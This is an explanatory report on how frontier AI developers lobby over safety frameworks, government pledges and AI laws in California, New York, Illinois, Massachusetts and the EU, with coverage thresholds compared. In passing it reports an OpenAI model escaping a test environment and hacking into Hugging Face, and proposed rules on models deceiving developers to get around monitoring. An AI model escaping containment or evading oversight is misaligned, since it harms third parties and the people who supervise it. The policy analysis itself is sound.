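# Frontier AI developers' lobbying on voluntary commitments and legal duties

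## What is the difference between a company's own safety rules and a legal duty?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. DeepSeek is among the best known in China.

Frontier AI developers write their own safety rules, sign pledges with governments and, in California and the European Union, must comply with statutes. They also lobby over which of their promises legislators should turn into law, which would change the consequences of breaking them. A company that skips a test it promised to run risks bad press, and it may also be fined if a law requires the test.

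A law must define which companies it applies to, its covered developers. Many AI laws do this using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute is a proxy for capability, and a company can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. California, for instance, classifies a model as "frontier" if its training takes more than 10^26 operations, and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties.

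The rules take four forms, in increasing order of legal force: a company's own safety framework, a pledge it makes jointly with a government, a statute that requires it to write and follow its own framework, and a statute that sets out the duty directly. One example, testing a new model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, shows how the four differ.

### A company's own framework

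A safety framework is a published document in which a company explains how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. On its own, the framework is a voluntary commitment, a promise that no statute requires.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical threats. A model counts as "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 did in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, connected to the right equipment, it could carry out the entire engineering or synthesis process without a human.

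OpenAI's staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. The tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reads a second report, on safeguards, and recommends for or against release. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

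Everyone in that chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Under OpenAI's framework, the company brings in an independent evaluator (an outside body that tests models or checks safety claims) only if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and a suitable evaluator is available. Employees can report a suspected breach, and the company then investigates itself and takes whatever corrective action it finds proportionate. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

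The company can also rewrite the whole document. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was doing so after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had crossed it. The 2025 text had already warned that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the changes.

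Anthropic calls the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework". One biological threshold concerns significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and another concerns new kinds of weapons. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it does not fix the tests in advance. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the reviewers do not judge whether the results were safe.

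Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. One of them, in May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026). That may well have been an improvement, but if it was not, outsiders have no standing to object.

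### A pledge made with a government

Companies sometimes make their promises in front of a government, as seven did at the White House in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, followed that September, according to a White House fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

The latest such pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The two-page accord has little on biology. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, including where biosecurity is at stake. They did not promise to run a particular test before release, and the accord sets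 no threshold at which a company must hold a model back.

The accord's checks look stronger on paper than those in a company's own framework. An internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee are all to examine the controls. But the companies hire the auditors themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to work out standards, so they will also decide most of the detail.

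Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirement. A company that breached it by quietly dropping its biological tests would risk its standing with the White House. That could matter a good deal to a firm that sells to the government, but the consequence is political, and its size depends on who is in office and how much they care.

Sometimes the government tests models itself, with the developer's consent. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, describes agreements under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release for their national security implications. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all signed one. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up another voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models. Its terms were still unpublished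 in September, when the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the president to release them. Outsiders therefore could not tell what the scheme involved, including for biology.

Executive orders can impose duties as well as invite cooperation. President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. It had more force than a pledge, but a president could revoke it with a signature. Trump did so on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

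### A law that makes a company follow its own framework

A statutory duty is harder to remove than a company's own safety rules. Legislators set it, and breaking it can lead to a penalty or a court order. Only another law or a court ruling can end it.

The leading American example is California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed routes to such harm include expert-level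 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The developer must describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for such risks, and how it reviews the findings when deciding whether to release a model. By the time it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

The Act requires a company to have safety rules but lets the company write them. It contains no biological test or pass mark, and it does not forbid the release of a model that does badly. However, if a company publishes a promise to run a biological test before each release and then skips one, the state's attorney general, and nobody else, can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The company may change its framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Using an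 independent evaluator is optional in California and compulsory under Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS lists as recently approved in mid-2026.

Turning an existing practice or voluntary commitment into a legal requirement is called codification, and California's legislators did this openly. They wrote in their findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the British research centre GovAI, also treats company frameworks as a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the EU.

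When the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, a developer that writes an exacting framework risks more penalties than one that writes a vague framework. Requiring every framework to cover certain topics only partly limits this problem. It also matters which document the law covers. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the documents it prepares to comply with laws such as SB 53. If those documents contain a weaker promise about biological testing than the policy does, Anthropic would not, on a plain reading, break its legal duty to follow its framework by departing from the policy. Misleading the public about the departure might still violate SB 53, which separately bars materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

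California's duty is also vulnerable because Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. Under a clause in SB 53, the law does not apply wherever federal law preempts it. In March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would preempt state AI laws it considers cumbersome.

### A law that sets the duty itself

The EU's AI Act goes further. CSIS counts four duties that it places on developers of the most capable general-purpose models: to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duty to evaluate applies whatever a developer's own framework says, and only the EU's legislators can repeal it. The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

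Even so, the Act does not specify a biological test. The four duties are broad, and a company may do the evaluation itself. Legislators left the detail to a Code of Practice, which companies can choose not to sign. The code calls for independent evaluators unless the model resembles one already accepted as safe or the company can find no qualified expert. Industry argued that the call for independent evaluators went beyond the Act, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The firmest of the four obligations therefore still depends on a voluntary document for much of its content.

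New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer whose biological tests gave worrying results could then have broken the law by releasing the model, even if it had followed its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed to remove that clause before she signed the Act in December, and the final version is close to California's law.

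### Landmarks from 2023 to the accord deadlines

- **July 21, 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **September 2023:** Eight more companies join them, and Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order requiring developers to share safety test results.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework.
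- **May 2024:** Leading AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **June 2024:** The EU enacts the AI Act.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- **September 29, 2025:** Governor Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 19, 2025:** Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
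- **January 1, 2026:** Most of SB 53 takes effect.
- **June 2, 2026:** President Trump signs the order behind the voluntary review of frontier models.
- **September 29, 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **December 3, 2026:** The White House and the signatories set deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
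- **December 31, 2026:** Deadline for each signatory to form an internal team and hire an external auditor.
- **January 31, 2027:** Deadline for minimum standards for internal controls, and target date for a board committee to review compliance.

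## What have frontier AI developers asked lawmakers to do?

Most of the large American developers have called for government regulation of AI at some point. But when a particular bill would bind them, they disagree with one another and sometimes contradict their own earlier statements. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, opposed California's strictest bill in 2024 and supported yearly audits by 2026. Anthropic first called for disclosure rules and now wants outside evaluators and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Google and Meta have opposed most of the bills, often through trade associations, and xAI has said little.

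### OpenAI

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and standards built around tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself onto other computers. No American legislature has since passed a law as strong as the one he proposed.

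OpenAI asked for less regulation in Brussels, where the EU's AI Act was still a draft. According to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group for stricter AI rules that compiled the companies' positions from press reports and letters, OpenAI lobbied EU officials in 2023 to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. The company also tried to delay transparency requirements and limit liability. Wanting light rules for GPT-4 is consistent with wanting licences for powerful future systems, but the rules OpenAI resisted were in a bill moving towards a vote, while nobody had yet drafted the licensing regime.

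In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI argued that duties such as third-party evaluation and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage, and that the bill could drive advanced research abroad. Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits in May 2023. In May 2025 he moved further from that position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

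The Future of Life Institute found no public position from OpenAI on SB 53, the milder bill that California enacted in 2025. But while the bill was pending, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom, urging California to "harmonize" with federal and global frameworks and warning that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The company suggested that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, so a voluntary commitment made elsewhere would in effect have satisfied a Californian statutory duty.

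OpenAI then tried to keep other states' laws close to California's. The legal news site Terms.Law (2026) reports that OpenAI pressed Governor Hochul to align New York's RAISE Act with California's law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until they have a de facto national standard. In 2026 OpenAI joined Anthropic in backing Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly third-party audits. The audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new state rules.

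In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security controls. The proposal addresses the kind of incident OpenAI had earlier that summer, when one of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

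The request was a real change of position for OpenAI, but a smaller one than Engadget implies. Engadget calls it a reversal because OpenAI "previously opposed the bill in 2024", but Senator Scott Wiener did not introduce SB 53 until 2025. The bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 was SB 1047. OpenAI had resisted an extra layer of Californian rules without publicly opposing SB 53 itself.

### Anthropic before 2026

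In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it would support SB 1047 only if they amended it. They accepted several of its changes, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and removing the attorney general's power to sue over lax safety practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", which the Future of Life Institute fairly describes as cautious support. Newsom vetoed the bill.

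In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed a law that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and certify that they were following it. With each release, they would also have to publish a system card reporting how they had tested the model and what they had found. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would apply. Small developers would be exempt.

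Anthropic's proposal would not have let a government stop a release or set a test. Anthropic argued that rigid official standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It acknowledged that the leading developers already did most of what it proposed. The law would have stopped them from withdrawing those disclosures later.

SB 53 was close to this design, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It warned that without such a law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also wanted more than the bill contained, including greater detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules as the technology changed. Anthropic said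 it still preferred a federal law but did not think California should wait for one.

### The duties in Anthropic's 2026 framework

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a much longer list of duties written mainly for the federal government. In the accompanying summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company said transparency alone was "no longer sufficient". Its main evidence was that its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

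The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development that could make the other three worse. Developers above a size threshold would have to test their models against each risk and publish a summary of the results. They would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and certify every year to a government agency that they had done so. Much of this resembles SB 53. The other duties go further:

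- **Risk reports.** At least every six months, the developer would publish an assessment of the risk that remains after its safeguards. It would cover models used only inside the company if they were substantially riskier than those on sale. An outsider should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the conclusion that full access would support.
- **Incident reports.** The developer would have 15 days to report a critical incident to the agency. Stolen model weights would count. So would a model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.
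- **Outside evaluation.** Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to begin engaging an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and ask questions. It would then publish its own review, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk.
- **Security.** The developer would protect its models and training systems against outsiders and its own staff, test those defences, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness it had found.

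Anthropic is firmer about these duties than about the power to block a model. It says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it lists options for doing so and suggests that legislators could start with a lighter one.

Under the main option, an agency could act if the developer failed to publish a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

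Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency's power. One would require it to go to court for each remedy, and another would bar it from acting on its own view of the risk. Under the second limit, the agency could block a model as dangerous only if the developer, or an evaluator the developer had engaged, had already found it dangerous. A lenient evaluator could therefore keep the agency from using the strongest power in the law. Anthropic recognises the risk that companies will seek out the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

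Even with those limits, this position differs greatly from the company's position in 2024, when it wanted California's attorney general to have less power to act before harm occurred. The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress is narrower than the framework's language suggests. According to the magazine Mother Jones, the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was imminent and as large as those SB 53 calls catastrophic.

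The company took the same programme to the states. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local policy, told WIRED that the transparency laws of 2025 were an important start but that self-reporting was no longer enough for the most powerful systems. Terms.Law describes the strategy as a ratchet, in which each new state law goes further than the last and raises the standard for the whole field. Illinois had added audits to the model set by California and New York, and Massachusetts was the next step.

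### Amodei's essays on pacing

In September 2026 Amodei went beyond the framework and called in an essay for a slowdown in frontier development. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). It was not yet a legislative request, and Anthropic's draft bill left out the essay's ideas. Anthony Cimino, the head of the company's federal affairs team, said the ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

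In a second essay, on November 30, Amodei proposed five rules for Congress to enact, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help improve future ones. The fifth rule would tie the pace of development to progress on safeguards, so that the government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits while its protections lagged behind.

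The June framework mostly covered models that companies put into use. The November rules would apply to the training run, and the waiting period addresses the use of AI to build stronger AI, which the framework had only asked developers to measure and report. Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Companies that complied would still be liable in court for the harm they cause.

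Anthropic has begun some of this voluntarily, on easier terms. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period, while the law Amodei proposes would require one roughly four to six times as long. It has also postponed the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If he is right, a long wait by Anthropic alone would achieve little, which may explain why the company has so far asked legislators for a stricter rule than it has been willing to follow by itself.

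### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google and Meta have been more consistent than OpenAI, mostly opposing legal duties. Google DeepMind lobbied EU institutions in 2022 and 2023 against classing general-purpose models as "high-risk", according to the Future of Life Institute. Google wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that build products with the models. Meta asked the EU to exempt open-source systems. At the time, it was giving away the weights of its main models, and a developer has little control over how people use a model they have downloaded.

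Both companies opposed SB 1047 in their own names, but since then they have worked more through trade groups. According to the Future of Life Institute, TechNet, which represents Google, opposed SB 53, arguing that its disclosure and reporting duties could expose trade secrets or magnify security weaknesses. In New York, two groups with ties to both companies, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, urged Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Trade groups let a company benefit from opposition without having to defend it, but a group's letter is weaker evidence of a company's view than the company's own letter because members can disagree.

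Microsoft made its clearest request in the same month as Altman's testimony. Its paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) called for a new agency to license highly capable models and the data centres that run them.

xAI has no public position on most of these laws. Musk wrote in August 2024 that SB 1047 was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it, making xAI's founder its most prominent supporter among the heads of the large developers. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, while Meta refused to sign any of it.

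The table sums up the positions of five companies up to the end of 2025. Most entries come from the Future of Life Institute, but those for OpenAI and Anthropic on the RAISE Act come from Terms.Law and WIRED.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sought weaker duties | None found | Sought weaker duties | Sought weaker duties and an open-source exemption | None found |
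| SB 1047 (California) | Opposed | Sought changes, then cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Musk in favour |
| SB 53 (California) | None on the bill; asked for harmonised rules | Endorsed | Opposed through a trade group | None found | None found |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Asked for alignment with California | Supported | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups | None found |
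| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Supported | Opposed | Supported | Supported | None found |

Chinese developers take part in rule-making differently, by helping to draft national standards. DeepSeek helped to draft a voluntary standard on the security of generative AI services, according to the Future of Life Institute, though the standard does not mention frontier risks. Alibaba helped to draft a binding standard on labelling AI-generated content.

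### The fight over Massachusetts

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported outside audits, at least in Illinois. In Massachusetts, they disagreed over what an outsider should examine and how often.

The bill was an economic development package, mostly about matters such as housing and business investment. The committee draft required large developers to have safety frameworks but left outside auditing to a study commission, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. An amendment from Senator Rush, printed in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), replaced the study with requirements. A large developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days. Once a year, a third party would audit whether the company had complied with the law's other requirements. Separately, an independent evaluator would assess the catastrophic risks of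 the company's models within 30 days of each risk report, and at least once every 120 days.

The amendment closely follows Anthropic's June framework, which was published six weeks earlier. Under both, the evaluator would judge whether the risk report's information is adequate, its analysis rigorous, and its redactions appropriate, and would say whether it disagrees with the report's claims. Both propose public or pooled funding for evaluators, a rating system, and support for "nascent organizations" that want to enter the field. The overlap is too close to be a coincidence, though it does not establish who drafted the amendment.

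The Senate passed the package on July 23 (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). It included the evaluations every 120 days, which would be a first for an American state, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). Each year, a developer would face at least three evaluations and one audit, compared with a single audit in Illinois.

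An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own safety rules and made the disclosures the law requires, while a Massachusetts evaluator would assess whether the models are dangerous, regardless of the company's rules. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois review was like checking a car's brake lights and wipers once a year, and that the Massachusetts one would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

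OpenAI argued that the evaluations in a state AI safety bill would delay the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators feared. It wanted states to follow Illinois instead. Google sided with OpenAI, according to The Information's headline, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic called the bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

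The amendment does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, which weakens OpenAI's point about delay. Evaluations follow a calendar, so a company could release a model the day after one review and months before the next. Any delay would be indirect, caused by the staff time that evaluators take up or by a company's reluctance to release a model just before a bad report.

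A better objection is that few organisations can carry out independent evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Under the amendment, the duty could begin on January 1, 2027 for companies that already qualify. The attorney general would have a year from the Act's effective date to produce a plan for the field, including standards for who counts as a qualified evaluator. The first evaluations could therefore take place before anyone had defined what makes a good evaluation. Companies would also pay their own evaluators unless the state found another source of money, but they could not make payment depend on the result.

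Anthropic got less than it had asked for in June. Ryan notes that the state could not use the evaluators' findings to halt AI development. The attorney general could, however, sue a company that broke the rules. Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of government affairs in North America, nevertheless defended the endorsement in Boston on September 29, saying that "the government needs to have the power to step in". Moberg (2026) discloses in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* that Anthropic sponsored the event. Barry Finegold, the bill's Senate champion, said at the same event that states should not really be writing AI law but would keep doing so until Congress acted.

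Governor Maura Healey left AI safeguards out of her own version of the package, and both she and the House would have to accept the Senate's safeguards for them to become law. In mid-November the bill was still with a six-member committee from both chambers, which had a deadline of January 5, 2027, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). Neither chamber held a roll-call vote in the last full week of November (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27*, 2026). As of early December the dispute was unresolved, and the AI provisions could still be dropped in a compromise that is mostly about other subjects.

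### Lobbying and election money

Companies that lobby Congress must report what they spend. For 2024, OpenAI reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million for lobbying on all subjects, including children's safety and tax. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones.

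These totals are poor evidence of what a company wants. Federal filings must name the bills and issues that lobbyists worked on, but not which side they took, so a company trying to strengthen a safety bill and one trying to defeat it can file similar reports. State records can reveal more. Mother Jones found that Anthropic had spent at least $90,000 in California over a year to promote data-centre development. That does not contradict the company's safety positions, but it shows that the company also lobbies for ordinary commercial reasons.

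Election spending is easier to interpret because the groups involved back named candidates. Two networks dominate this spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), supports lighter regulation. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its founding donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The opposing network, Public First Action, is a nonprofit with allied super PACs that supports transparency rules and opposes preemption of state laws. It had raised nearly $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic and $1 million from Amodei personally.

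By October 2026 Public First Action had spent about $23 million on primaries and $1 million on the general election. Around half supported Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and whom Leading the Future had named as its first target. Another $3.5 million supported Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic later said the group could not use its donation for election advertisements. However, a donation that pays a group's other costs frees other money for advertising, which weakens the restriction.

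Anthropic's political spending is consistent with its public statements. It supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and it funds a group that campaigns for the legislators who wrote them.

OpenAI's position is harder to determine. The company has endorsed audits in Illinois and asked California for a stronger SB 53, while its president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund a campaign against the sponsor of New York's law. Brockman's donations are his own and don't necessarily reflect the company's politics, but a legislator would reasonably consider them when deciding how seriously to take OpenAI's requests for regulation.

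Meta has shown its position more through spending than through public statements. It took no public position on SB 53, but in September 2025, the month Newsom signed the law, it launched its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into it to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. Google's spending is the hardest to trace because much of its opposition to state bills has gone through trade groups whose members share the cost.

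## Which developers would the rules cover, and which would be exempt?

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how often outsiders should examine a model, but both want Congress to exempt small developers. Defining "small" is difficult because a company with almost no sales can have a powerful model, and one with large sales can have a harmless model. Most laws and proposals therefore combine a test based on the model's training compute with one based on the company's revenue or spending.

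### The tests in the laws and proposals

California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the developer. All frontier developers have light duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The heavier duties, including the safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory controlled by a big company therefore qualifies even if its own revenue is small.

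New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to JD Supra. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The amended version replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, and enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also dropped the distillation clause. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

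Illinois kept the same two numbers in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The EU sets its main threshold ten times lower and has no test of company size. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an annotated text of that part of the AI Act, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright, start at around 10^23 operations, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

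In July 2025 Anthropic proposed combining computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending to set the threshold, but it gave figures only for company size, and only as examples. Its more exact June 2026 framework would cover a developer whose models need more than 10^25 operations if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would count only spending on training. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law gives no threshold, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology.

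| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act as amended (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | Over 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission | No test |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | No figure | Examples: revenue of about $100 million a year, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion |
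| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| ARI, August 2026 | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |

### Four invented firms

Suppose four firms, A, B, C and D, all offer their models in California and the EU. A earns almost all its revenue from AI. C publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, and D is a small company that fine-tunes other developers' models.

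| Firm | SB 53 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk duties) | Anthropic's June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3×10^26 FLOP, $20 billion revenue | Covered, heavier duties | Covered | Covered |
| B: 2×10^26 FLOP, $50 million revenue, $1.5 billion research spending | Covered, light duties only | Covered | Covered, through research spending |
| C: 5×10^25 FLOP, $200 million revenue, $300 million research spending | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
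| D: 10^24 FLOP spent on adapting others' models | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

B's model is twice as large as California's threshold, yet B does not have to write a safety framework because its revenue is too low. Anthropic's framework would cover B in full. New York's original Act probably would have too, since B has a research budget of $1.5 billion and is likely to have spent more than $100 million on computing. When New York adopted California's revenue test, it moved firms like B into the light tier.

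C is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Publishing the weights does not exempt it in Europe, because the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models end once a model poses systemic risk. Anthropic's framework would not cover C either, because its model is large enough but the company earns and spends too little. C's $200 million in revenue would have passed the cutoff of roughly $100 million that Anthropic suggested in 2025, so the newer framework exempts more companies like C, while imposing much heavier duties on those it covers.

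D is exempt in California because the statute counts the computing power a developer itself used, not the computing power used to build the model it started from. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are also outside New York's Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

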